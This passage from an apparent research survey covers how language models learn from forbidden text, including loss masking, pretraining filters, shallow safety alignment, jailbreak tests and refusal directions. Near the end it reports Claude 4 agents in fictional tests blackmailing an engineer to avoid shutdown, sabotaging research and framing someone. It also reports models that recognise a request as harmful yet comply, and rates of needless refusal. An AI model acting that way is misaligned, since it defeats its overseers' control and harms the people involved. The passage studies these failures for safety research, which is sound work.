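O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid accidental cues by inventing a token with no earlier meaning. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents about a "quarantine" mode, marked by the new token, in which AI systems that otherwise behave well behave unsafely. After teaching the model to hold conversations, they fine-tuned it on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice while telling it in the system prompt that it was in this mode. They then tested it without the token.

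The table gives the average percentage of bad responses for advice like that in the training data and for six tests of other misbehavior. The first row is for a model that had the same system prompts during fine-tuning but hadn't trained on the documents. The other rows are for the model that had trained on them.

| Prompt during the test | Dangerous advice | Other misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no earlier documents | 49 | 41 |
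| Ordinary prompt | 21 | 17 |
| "Sandbox" mode | 38 | 27 |
| "Simulation" mode | 43 | 33 |
| "Quarantine" mode | 51 | 37 |

The documents more than halved both rates under an ordinary prompt. But including the word "quarantine" in the prompt brought most of the misbehavior back, even without the special token. Before the fine-tuning on bad advice, none of these prompts had produced a rate above 2 percent. The model also kept harmless features of the training data, such as answering in German, so it wasn't ignoring everything it learned in quarantine mode.

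The method was also hard to tune. It didn't work consistently at 30 billion parameters, and using six times as many documents made the 120-billion-parameter model worse. Documents about a mode in which the AI only talks about baking, or about a famous bridge, also gave some protection, which suggests part of the benefit doesn't depend on the documents' safety content. O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary inoculation prompting reduced dangerous advice more than this method did, and reduced other misbehavior by about the same amount.

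### Keeping a bad passage but not imitating it

A developer can let the model read a leak without training it to write one by masking the loss, which means computing no loss on the leak's tokens. Suppose a transcript reads, "She lives at 14 Alder Road. Sorry, I shouldn't have told you that." The developer masks the first sentence and trains only on the second. Training then doesn't directly make the first sentence more likely, but the model still reads it in the context and has to use it to predict the apology.

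Wang and colleagues compared masking with ordinary imitation of the same bad text. They took a nearly finished billion-parameter model, whose training data had been strictly filtered for toxicity, and trained it on another 4 billion tokens, about 5 percent of them from toxic Reddit discussions. One version imitated everything, and the other had the loss masked on every sentence that a classifier flagged as toxic or possibly toxic. The masked version wrote far less toxic text than the version that imitated everything, and a probe using the masked version's internal activity could separate toxic from harmless comments more accurately. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences gave no such improvement, so the toxic sentences were useful even though the model was never trained to imitate them.

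A second experiment used a rule that is easier to check. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors, trying to teach it the facts without teaching it to write the authors' names. They masked the names in one version and penalized them with the unlikelihood loss in another.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
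| Imitating the full text | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masking the names | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Penalizing the names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The original model often copied names from the questions. After masking, the model mostly wrote "he" or "she" instead, although the loss never directly penalized names. A likely reason is that the masked model imitated only the other words, so it learned to prefer sentence openings such as "Having been brought up by". Softmax then made names less likely, as it does with any output that the demonstrations don't use.

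The penalty reduced names only a little further, which is evidence that imitating permitted words can be enough for a simple prohibition. But that rule banned every author's name in every answer. The shop permits some addresses, so it would have to mask only the leaks, which again requires someone to label them.

Masking can also teach a model to recover from a mistake it has already begun. In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply it to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They first have the model reason about a harmful request without any safety rules. They then place part of the resulting bad reasoning at the start of a new response and give the model a list of rules. The model has to continue from the bad start and correct it. If it still doesn't refuse, they add a hint that the request is harmful and that the reasoning so far may be wrong.

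A separate classifier then keeps the responses that refuse harmful requests or help with harmless ones. Wu and colleagues fine-tune the original model on these responses without the rules in the prompt. If x is the request, ẑ the bad beginning, z the corrected reasoning and y the answer, the loss is

−log p(z, y | x, ẑ).

The bad beginning appears only as context, so the loss doesn't reward the model for writing it. The researchers then use the fine-tuned model to generate better corrections and repeat the process.

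In tests of six ways to trick a model into answering harmful requests, the original 14-billion-parameter model responded safely 21.9 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on its own rule-guided reasoning raised this to 81.1 percent, and the full method raised it to 93.6 percent. In tests of needless refusal, the model refused 11.6 percent of requests. Removing the bad beginnings and the hints together made the method less effective. Wu and colleagues didn't report a version trained to imitate the bad beginnings, so their results support practicing corrections but don't show how much masking them contributed.

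This kind of practice would suit the shop's bot well, because clean transcripts never show an agent stopping after "She lives at". A transcript with a leak followed by a correction can show this, and masking the leaked words from the loss keeps training from making the bot more likely to say them.

### What a model loses when developers filter its pretraining text

All these designs require the developer to keep some forbidden text. Removing it is simpler and reduces bad output. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text with different amounts of toxic material removed. The most heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it. The model that did best on every identification test was trained on data with some of the least toxic documents removed instead.

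Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text before testing it. The filtered models were still worse at identifying toxic text after this training, though the differences were probably modest. A related experiment removed whole sources. Leaving out books, which contain a lot of strong language, reduced identification accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the test.

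Filtering also hurt question answering. The strictest filter removed 39 percent of the text and reduced average performance by 2.7 percent. Having less text may explain some of that loss but not all of it, because removing the least toxic 8 percent improved performance by 1.7 percent.

A filtered model may also be harder to correct later. Li and colleagues, who found that steering worked better on models pretrained with some 4chan posts, also tried ordinary fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on prompts about demographic groups for models pretrained with no 4chan text and with 10 percent 4chan text.

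| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic but ended up less toxic after every correction. Its advantage was less than two points after fine-tuning on good responses, but more than eleven after DPO. This suggests that knowledge of bad text helps more when later training or steering acts against that text than when the model only imitates good responses. However, the fine-tuning data consisted of general instructions, and demonstrations aimed at reducing toxicity might have worked better.

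Li and colleagues attribute the result to how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so some concepts share directions. If toxic text is rare in training, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, in which case pushing against toxicity also damages those concepts. When they trained a tiny model on artificial sequences, the overlap decreased as a rare kind of sequence became more common.

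The measured losses fit this explanation. Strong steering of the model trained without 4chan text raised its imitation loss on ordinary web text from 2.60 to 2.88 nats per token. Weak steering of the 4chan model resulted in lower toxicity and raised the loss only from 2.62 to 2.65. But strong steering of the 4chan model, which produced the toxicity score of 2.6 in the table, raised the loss to 3.23, a large loss of quality. Steering eventually became less effective as the share of 4chan text rose above 10 percent.

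### The case for filtering anyway

The experiments on toxicity assume that a developer will control the model's later training and use. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that filtering is the safer option for dangerous knowledge because safeguards added after pretraining are still weak. A developer that later needs some of that knowledge for a legitimate purpose can train the model on the missing text at reasonable cost, while an attacker would find this expensive. The paper concedes that filtering is hard to get right when information has both good and bad uses and the concern is what the model does with it.

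Other recent work favors adding text over removing it when the aim is to change behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that inserting documents about well-behaved AI systems improved models more than only removing discussions of misbehaving ones. It still recommends filtering in some cases, perhaps including especially harmful examples of model behavior that later training doesn't address. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) objects to relying on either filtering or rewriting, because a model can combine harmless pieces into a harmful output. For example, a bot with a customer's record in its prompt could give out her address even if its training data contained no leaks. The paper proposes inserting short reflections on safety throughout the pretraining text.

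Developers can use more than one approach to forbidden text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information from a model's pretraining data, then training a copy of the model on data about the principles it should follow. The final model learned from both that copy and another trained for general ability.

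## Testing whether a compliant model recognises a violation

Suppose the shop's bot has gone a year without leaking an address. It may have learned that other people's addresses are off limits, or that good agents apologize and offer to pass on a message when a call goes a certain way. Both kinds of bot behave the same on ordinary calls, so to tell which kind it has, the shop has to find situations where they would differ.

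A supervisor could show the bot two replies to the same caller and ask which one an agent may send. A bot that has learned the rule should choose correctly even though the task doesn't call for an apology. Its verdict also shouldn't depend on whether the supervisor asks for an explanation, a yes or no, or a letter. The supervisor could check what the bot does when a reply lacks the usual polite opening. Researchers with access to the bot's internal activity can look for a signal that tracks whether a request is harmful, whether or not the bot refuses it. (Anthropic and others also test models in situations unlike those in training.)

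Each of these tests can mislead. A bot may choose wrongly because it is bad at multiple-choice questions. It may choose correctly because pretraining taught it what a leak is, while its own replies still follow habit. Judging whether a reply breaks a rule is also harder in principle than following the rule, as Karbasi and colleagues' theorem about auditors shows.

Refusal counts have a problem of their own, because they mix the ability to tell forbidden requests from permitted ones with a general readiness to refuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgment, separates the two. If a bot refuses a share H of forbidden requests and a share F of permitted ones, its sensitivity is

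d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A bot that refuses 90 percent of forbidden requests and 30 percent of permitted ones has a sensitivity of 1.81. If a sterner instruction raises those rates to 97 and 53 percent, the bot leaks less, but its sensitivity is still 1.81.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) examines how 13 models respond to different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. The type of prompt affected both the models' readiness to refuse and their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, but it affected their readiness to refuse more. Making the instructions clearer changed only their readiness to refuse.

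### The "Fake Alignment" experiment

*Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that a model can sound safe without recognizing what is unsafe. It tested 14 chat models on questions about fairness, harm to individuals, legality, privacy and civic virtue, asking each question in two forms. In the open form, the model answered freely and GPT-4 judged whether the answer was harmful. In the choice form, the model picked the better of two written answers, one safe and one harmful. The researchers repeated each choice question with the options swapped and counted it as passed only if the model was right every time.

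On average, the models answered about 95 percent of the open questions safely but passed only 51 percent of the choice questions. To check whether the choice format caused the gap, Wang and colleagues also asked the models 100 science questions in both formats. Those averages were much closer, at 82 percent for open questions and 76 percent for choice questions. The table gives the percentages for five of the models.

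| Model | Safety, open | Safety, choice | Science, choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| Vicuna-13B | 96 | 58.67 | 77 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 97.33 | 20 | 65 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 85.33 | 17.33 | 71 |
| MOSS-SFT | 94.67 | 10.67 | 52 |

MOSS-SFT, a 16-billion-parameter model whose safety training consisted only of imitation, had the widest gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models memorize a style of answering safety questions without learning what makes an answer safe.

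They then gave MOSS-SFT more of the same training, using the safe options as the answers to imitate on the open questions. Its open score rose to 100 percent and its choice score fell to 6.67 percent. The percentages imply a test of 75 questions, so the fall was from eight correct choices to five and could be chance. The lack of improvement matters more, because the model had learned to produce the safe answers but still rarely picked them when they appeared next to harmful ones. ChatGLM2's choice score rose only from 17.33 to 29.33 percent after the same training.

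MOSS-SFT's results on the science questions weaken the case against it. It got only 52 percent right in multiple-choice form, which is better than guessing among four options but far below most of the other models. The scoring also makes its safety result look worse, because a model passes a safety question only if it answers correctly with the two options in both orders. A model that always answers "A" would get half the questions right in either order but pass none. Random guessing would pass a quarter. MOSS-SFT passed 10.67 percent, which could mean that it preferred harmful answers or that it mostly chose the same letter. Wang and colleagues describe swapping the options only for the safety questions, so the science and safety scores probably aren't comparable.

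The wording of the task may also have mattered. The models had to choose the "better" answer, and a harmful answer that does what the user wants could seem better to a model trained to be helpful. In another version, the models first judged whether each option was safe and then chose the safer one. Baichuan2-7B's score rose from 20 to 46.67 percent, so part of its failure was due to the wording. MOSS-SFT scored 9.33 percent on this version, and showing it three solved examples didn't help either.

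ChatGLM2 and Baichuan2 are better evidence that safe answers and poor judgment can go together, since both did reasonably well on multiple-choice science questions. But the evidence that imitation causes the poor judgment comes mostly from MOSS-SFT. Vicuna also learned by imitation, from conversations people had with ChatGPT, yet Vicuna-13B passed more than half of the multiple-choice safety questions.

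Wang and colleagues closed most of the gap in five of the 14 models. They wrote a good and a bad option for each of more than 900 safety questions and trained the models to pick the good one. Nearly all of these models then gave safe responses in both forms on more than 80 percent of the test questions. ChatGLM2 improved by 69 points. The models imitated only correct choices, but the bad options were in the prompts, so this training used labelled violations. It also gave the models practice with the test format. Wang and colleagues didn't compare these models with any trained on the good answers alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from seeing bad answers.

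### Newer models, and the opposite gap

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the closest replication on current models, found a much smaller difference. Five models, including GPT-5.2, took a test of social bias in both forms. They gave unbiased answers 99.2 percent of the time when answering freely and 94.3 percent when choosing from options. The same models scored 9.2 points higher on general-knowledge questions in the choice form, so difficulty with the format can't explain their lower safety score. However, models can hedge when answering freely but must commit to an answer when choosing. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the answer format can still affect whether a model refuses a harmful request, even with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Adding an explicit option to refuse largely restored refusals in several strong models.

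Studies from 2025 and 2026 often find the opposite gap, in which a model recognizes a violation and commits it anyway. In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave seven models disguised harmful requests and separately asked them whether the requests were harmful. Qwen2.5-72B identified all of the requests as harmful but responded safely to only 21 percent.

A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, had both kinds of mismatch. In 21 percent of cases it judged the request harmful and still complied. In another 15 percent it judged the request harmless but still gave a safe response, as we would expect from a learned manner of speaking. When Ding and colleagues added a reminder to be responsible, the first kind fell to 2 percent but the second rose to 27 percent, so the model became more cautious but its responses still often didn't match its judgments.

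After imitation training on safe responses written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3.1-8B's judgment and behavior disagreed in 4 percent of cases, down from 36 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure fell from 68 to 6 percent. Ding and colleagues did slightly better with reinforcement learning, in which the model judged its own responses and got the highest reward for responding safely to a request it considered harmful. This reduced mismatches to zero in one model and 1 percent in the other, but it used violations that the models had produced and labelled themselves. The imitation result is still evidence that good examples can connect a model's judgment with its behavior, at least for requests of the kinds in this test.

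The size of the gap depends heavily on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measures how often models with downloadable weights correctly identify a plan as harmful but provide guidance for it anyway. The rate was 4 percent for human trafficking and 79 percent for surveillance. Models can also fail to recognize the harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that models judge overt harm such as violence fairly reliably, but not unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The shop's rule is more like surveillance and finance than violence, because the words of a leak are harmless in themselves.

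### Safety training in the first few words

If a model has learned mainly how a refusal begins, its training should have changed the start of its replies much more than the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in Llama 2 and Gemma models. They compared the probabilities that each safety-trained model and its base model gave to each token in harmful replies. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

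Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues showed that such an opening can prevent most harmful responses even in models with no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. For Gemma-7B's base version, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Pretraining had already taught both models how a refusal continues, so safety training could get most of its effect just by making the opening more likely.

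This shortcut can fail once a violation has begun. Suppose training cuts the chance that the shop's bot writes "She lives at" from 0.1 to 0.0001 but leaves the chance that the address then follows at 0.9. The bot now leaks the address a thousand times less often, but it is just as likely to finish the leak once those three words appear. In tests by Qi and colleagues, safety-trained models almost never started a harmful reply, but once one had begun, they continued it in about half of cases.

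Demonstrations don't teach a model to refuse after it has started breaking a rule, because people don't write replies that do this. On-policy reinforcement learning doesn't reliably teach it either, because once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever samples a bad beginning and so is rarely penalised for continuing one.

Qi and colleagues repaired the gap with 256 recovery examples. Each combined a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful reply and a refusal. As in Wu and colleagues' training on corrected reasoning, the model imitated only the refusal. Half of the training cases had no harmful beginning, and in the rest it had a random length of up to 100 tokens. Qi and colleagues also trained the model on its own earlier answers to ordinary requests to preserve its other abilities.

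After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued fewer than 5 percent of the harmful beginnings, down from about half. It also did better in two other kinds of test, though its resistance was less complete. Its win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. Imitating permitted text thus taught the model to stop partway through a violation, but the developers had to write the beginnings of the violations.

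A separate experiment shows how much a model's safety depends on the opening words of its response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize ordinary conversations, which raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. When they repeated the fine-tuning with a loss that discouraged changes to the probabilities of the first five response tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2 percent, and the summaries were almost as good.

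These findings show where in a reply safety training acts, but not what the model recognizes. A model has read the whole request before it writes its first word, so it could choose between "I cannot" and "Sure" based on an accurate judgment of harm or just on a few alarming words. To find out which, researchers have to look at the model's internal activity before the reply begins.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

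Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined a model's internal activity at two points in the prompt. The first is the last token of the user's request. The second is just before the model starts to reply, after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At both points, they compared requests the model had handled correctly with harmful requests it had accepted and harmless ones it had refused.

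When the model accepted a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request resembled its activity for other harmful requests. Just before the reply, it resembled the activity for harmless requests that the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. So activity at the end of the request mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while activity just before the reply mainly reflected whether the model was about to accept or refuse.

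A correlation like this could have other causes, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the model's activity. They calculated the average difference in activity between harmful and harmless requests at the earlier point, which gave them a "harmfulness direction", and found a "refusal direction" at the later point. Adding either one to the model's activity made it refuse harmless requests. They then followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" if the request was harmless. Adding the harmfulness direction switched the model's answer for a harmless request to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

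This is good evidence that the models had a representation of harm separate from the habit of refusing. After retraining meant to remove refusals, the models accepted harmful requests, but the internal harmfulness signal was largely unchanged. That agrees with the study of 138 fine-tuned models described earlier, in which probes could still detect harmful requests after refusals had weakened. *HARC* (2026) uses the same two directions, tracks them through the model's replies, and trains models to link them more tightly.

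The researchers' post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* adds that the harmfulness direction varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does. A model may therefore represent several kinds of harm separately but have one general way of refusing. If so, fine-tuning that weakens refusals on one subject could also weaken them on all the others.

These experiments used models that had gone through their developers' full training, so they don't show where the harmfulness signal came from. They also don't show that the models represent any particular rule. A signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones would be of little use to the shop, because its bot has to treat the same question differently depending on who asks it.

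### Imitation, DPO and unlearning inside a network

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, compared how different kinds of training change a network. They trained small models on an artificial language in which every input combines a task with some material. In an English equivalent, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not, so a model can't tell whether an input is safe from the task or the material alone. They taught copies of the model to respond to unsafe inputs with a special token that stood for a refusal. One copy learned only by imitating the right responses. The others also trained on wrong ones, using either DPO or a form of unlearning that lowers the probability of the wrong response and raises that of the right one.

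To measure how far apart each model kept safe and unsafe inputs, the researchers averaged its internal activity separately for each group. For each input, they then calculated how much farther its activity was from the unsafe average than from the safe average. All three methods moved the two groups apart, but DPO and unlearning moved them farther than imitation did. The models trained on wrong responses were also harder to trick.

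The difference looks like one of degree. Safety training had made a small change to the network's weights that acted mainly on unsafe inputs. Jain and colleagues could strengthen this change by adding it to the original weights more than once:

new weights = original weights + α × change.

Setting α = 1 gives the trained model. Raising α above 1 made the model trained by imitation substantially harder to trick, and it performed as well as before on safe inputs. Imitation had apparently changed the model in a useful direction, but not far enough. This is consistent with the loss, since the gradient from a demonstration shrinks as the model learns to predict it well.

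Jain and colleagues also found a separation between safe and unsafe requests in the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Those models had already undergone several kinds of training, so only the experiments with the artificial language can be used to compare methods. Those experiments gave imitation an advantage in one respect, because the demonstrations included many unsafe inputs with the correct refusal, whereas ten thousand conversations about refunds would contain almost none.

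Jain and colleagues found that when an input tricked one of the small models, the model's internal activity resembled its activity on a safe input, as if it hadn't recognised the problem. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which some disguised requests kept a strong harmfulness signal and lost only the refusal signal. Where the activity was measured may explain the difference. Jain and colleagues measured it from the end of the input onward, as the model produced its response, which is where refusal dominated in the larger models. Their two groups may therefore reflect what the model was about to do as much as what it had recognised.

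### What models represent but fail to use

Even if a model has a representation of harm, its training still has to connect that representation with what it writes. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied this kind of connection in six base models and their post-trained versions, using judgments with known answers. One task was to say whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Probes of the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, but the models answered poorly and often rated human texts as more likely to be by an AI. Post-training made their answers worse on average, reducing sensitivity by 0.34.

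Further training had the opposite effect on a second task, which was to classify statements, including ones containing "not", as true or false. Probes could detect almost perfectly in every model whether a statement was true, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected this. In the two models with published versions from each training stage, Laubrock traced the changes in answers about authorship to supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage. Imitation can evidently change how a model uses what it represents, but the change isn't always an improvement.

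Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong on chat messages. It had learned from the labels to rely on a feature that distinguishes human from AI writing in news but has the opposite meaning in chats.

A model's actions can also fail to follow its stated judgment. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) examines agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Information about safety remained readable in their internal activity while they were choosing an action. But altering the activity that controlled an agent's stated verdict changed the verdict strongly and the choice of action much less, even when the agent had given its verdict earlier in the same task. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares what models call right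 when observing a scenario with what they do when acting in it, and attributes the gap to post-training.

A shop that tests its bot by asking about past transcripts is testing how the bot judges calls, not how it will act. The shop needs to test both on the same cases, by having the bot judge a call in one test and handle it in the other.

### How far a few refusals reach

Training on a small set of refusals often teaches a model to refuse a much wider range of requests than the set contains. Lu and colleagues cite a result by Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in which refusals made up about 5 percent of the training examples and the model responded safely to about 95 percent of harmful prompts. In Lu and colleagues' own experiment, described earlier, 1,000 refusals brought two of three models above 90 percent, and none of the replies in the training data broke a rule.

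The influence they measured between requests suggests why so few examples were enough. It was already strong between harmful requests before fine-tuning, which hardly changed it. The refusals only had to attach a response to a group that pretraining had already formed. This explanation also fits the base models that completed refusals so well for Qi and colleagues, since those models had learned from web text alone how people continue after declining.

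But the group that pretraining supplies may not match the rule, as the needless refusals in the experiment by Lu and colleagues showed.

Refusing harmful requests beyond the training set also doesn't show that a model has connected its refusals with the reason for them. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, fine-tuned a model on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, pairing every harmful one with the same refusal. In another version, they replaced the refusal with a fluent sentence that had nothing to do with the request. Both models learned their sentence within about 100 steps and gave it almost word for word in response to harmful requests they hadn't trained on. The irrelevant sentence generalised as easily as the refusal. If the second model still answered harmless requests normally, it must have been able to distinguish them from harmful ones,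 but its response to the harmful ones expressed no judgment about them.

Safety training with fixed refusals was also easy to undo. After this training, Mistral-7B gave harmful responses to 24 percent of test requests, and further fine-tuning on ordinary data raised this to 87 percent. When the safety training used safe responses that addressed the particular request, the rate rose from 11 to 70 percent, so the model kept more of its protection but still lost most of it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar ordering of the two methods with Qwen2.5-7B.

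Irrelevant features of a request can weaken refusals as well. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (*When Style Breaks Safety*, 2025) took 2,134 harmful requests and removed any wording that only specified the form of the answer, such as a request for a list. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the original requests than with the stripped versions. Fine-tuning a model on harmless requests in one of these styles made it more likely to comply with harmful requests in the same style. The model had apparently learned to treat the style as a sign that a request was harmless.

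Good examples remedied this problem too. Xiao and colleagues added a small number of safe responses to harmful requests, written in the same mix of styles as the rest of the fine-tuning data. In three models, this preserved safety better than five other defenses. Style no longer distinguished harmless requests from harmful ones, so the models had to rely on something else.

The shop can't count on its refusal training generalising as widely as training to refuse help with weapons. Web text treats bomb-making as dangerous in nearly every context, but whether it's harmless to share a delivery address depends on who is asking. If pretraining has taught the bot to group calls by topic, training it on a few hundred refusals to strangers could make it refuse every question about an address, even from the customer who lives there.

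## Adding the reasons for a rule to good demonstrations

When one of the shop's agents says "I can't give that out, but I can pass on a message", several rules could explain her reply. The shop may let agents give a customer's address only to that customer, or it may forbid them to read out an address to anyone. Or the agent may refuse every caller who sounds impatient. If each rule would make her say the same words with the same probability, a learner can't tell which one she is following from this transcript or from ten thousand more like it.

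Now suppose the agent adds, "because it's up to her who knows where she lives". An agent who follows the owner-only rule might say this in one such call in ten, and an agent who may never read out an address might say it in one in a thousand. Hearing the reason therefore multiplies the odds of the owner-only rule over the blanket ban by a hundred. The reason also applies to requests that aren't in the transcripts, such as a caller asking for directions to the house.

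In imitation training, the reason is just more text to predict. A model that tracks who owns the address will predict the reason better than one that reacts to the word "address", so the loss now favors tracking ownership. But the loss doesn't require the model to use that information when it decides whether to refuse. Zhang and colleagues' model learned to answer harmful requests with an irrelevant sentence as readily as with a refusal, and a bot could learn to recite a reason in the same way.

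### One set of demonstrations, two explanations

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation can change what a model learns from the same demonstrations. The demonstrations were chat transcripts in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Either a liking for affordable things or a liking for American things could explain these preferences.

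The researchers wrote two model specs, which are documents describing how a model should behave. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on synthetic documents discussing the first spec, and another copy on synthetic documents discussing the second. They call this stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies to imitate the same cheese transcripts.

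The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in subjects such as art, transportation and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents must have caused this difference, because the demonstrations were identical. The demonstrations mattered too, since copies trained on the documents and general instructions, but not on the cheese demonstrations, showed the intended values less strongly.

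### Ten thousand good transcripts with little effect

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models acting as autonomous agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured such behavior with honeypots, scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an apparent opportunity to reach it through misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time across three honeypots, which tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

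Kutasov and colleagues began by training on scenarios very similar to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and an automated judge discarded every transcript in which the assistant misbehaved. Imitating about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced misconduct only to 15 percent. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in its reinforcement learning worked even less well. The researchers think that model judged such situations poorly.

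Next, the researchers added instructions to Claude's system prompt while it wrote the responses, for example to be open about uncertainty and to argue against unjust rules without breaking them. They deleted these instructions before training and again kept only transcripts with good conduct. The new responses discussed the model's ethics and values more often, while the earlier ones had tended to ignore the possibility of misconduct. Training on the best version of these responses reduced misconduct to about 3 percent. Comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the improvement.

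| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in honeypots | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without improving the prompts | – | 2% |
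| Advice, without rewriting the responses | – | 19% |

The reasoning in these transcripts was part of the visible response. Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the separate thinking that newer models do before they answer.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training on the honeypot transcripts taught the model to pass one kind of test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that training it only to behave well in such scenarios didn't improve its results on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior. The training therefore made the honeypot test less useful as a warning sign without making the model much safer.

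They therefore built a set of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defenses should be able to act without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers and suggests ways to speed up human approval instead of bypassing it. These conversations look very different from the honeypots because the assistant takes no actions and has nothing to gain.

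Three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts with ethical reasoning. The model trained on advice also did better on the broader assessment than the models trained on the smaller and larger honeypot sets. The advice differed from the tests in both subject and format, so these results are good evidence that the lesson carried over to unfamiliar situations.

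In the last step of making the advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and priorities Claude should have, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, misconduct fell only from 22 to 19 percent. Training on ethical dilemmas evidently helped little unless the answers were very good.

It is less certain that the reasons caused the difference, because rewriting could also have improved the advice itself, its tone or its attention to the user's problem. Claude had written the unrevised answers under an instruction to follow the constitution, so they presumably weren't thoughtless. To isolate the effect of the reasons, the researchers would have had to delete the explanations from the rewritten answers and leave the recommendations unchanged.

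Kutasov and colleagues list other limitations. They worked mainly with two sizes of Claude model and with Anthropic's own training system, so other developers may get different results. Their tests cover a limited set of situations. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

### Violations that a good answer mentions

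In these experiments, the model imitated only good conduct, and its rate of forbidden behavior fell from 22 to about 1 percent. This shows that a developer can greatly reduce forbidden behavior without penalizing examples of it. But the good responses often described the forbidden behavior. In one training transcript, the assistant considers altering performance data and says that this would falsify records. In the blackmail test, a model trained on the advice set listed blackmail as its first option and rejected it as manipulative.

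The loss treats such responses as positive examples, like any other text the model imitates. But the sentence "I could threaten him, but that would be wrong" gives a learner much the same information as a threat labelled as forbidden. In Gold's game, one labelled violation was enough to identify a rule book that no number of permitted items could identify. Anthropic's results don't conflict with that theory, because sentences like these put the label inside the permitted text.

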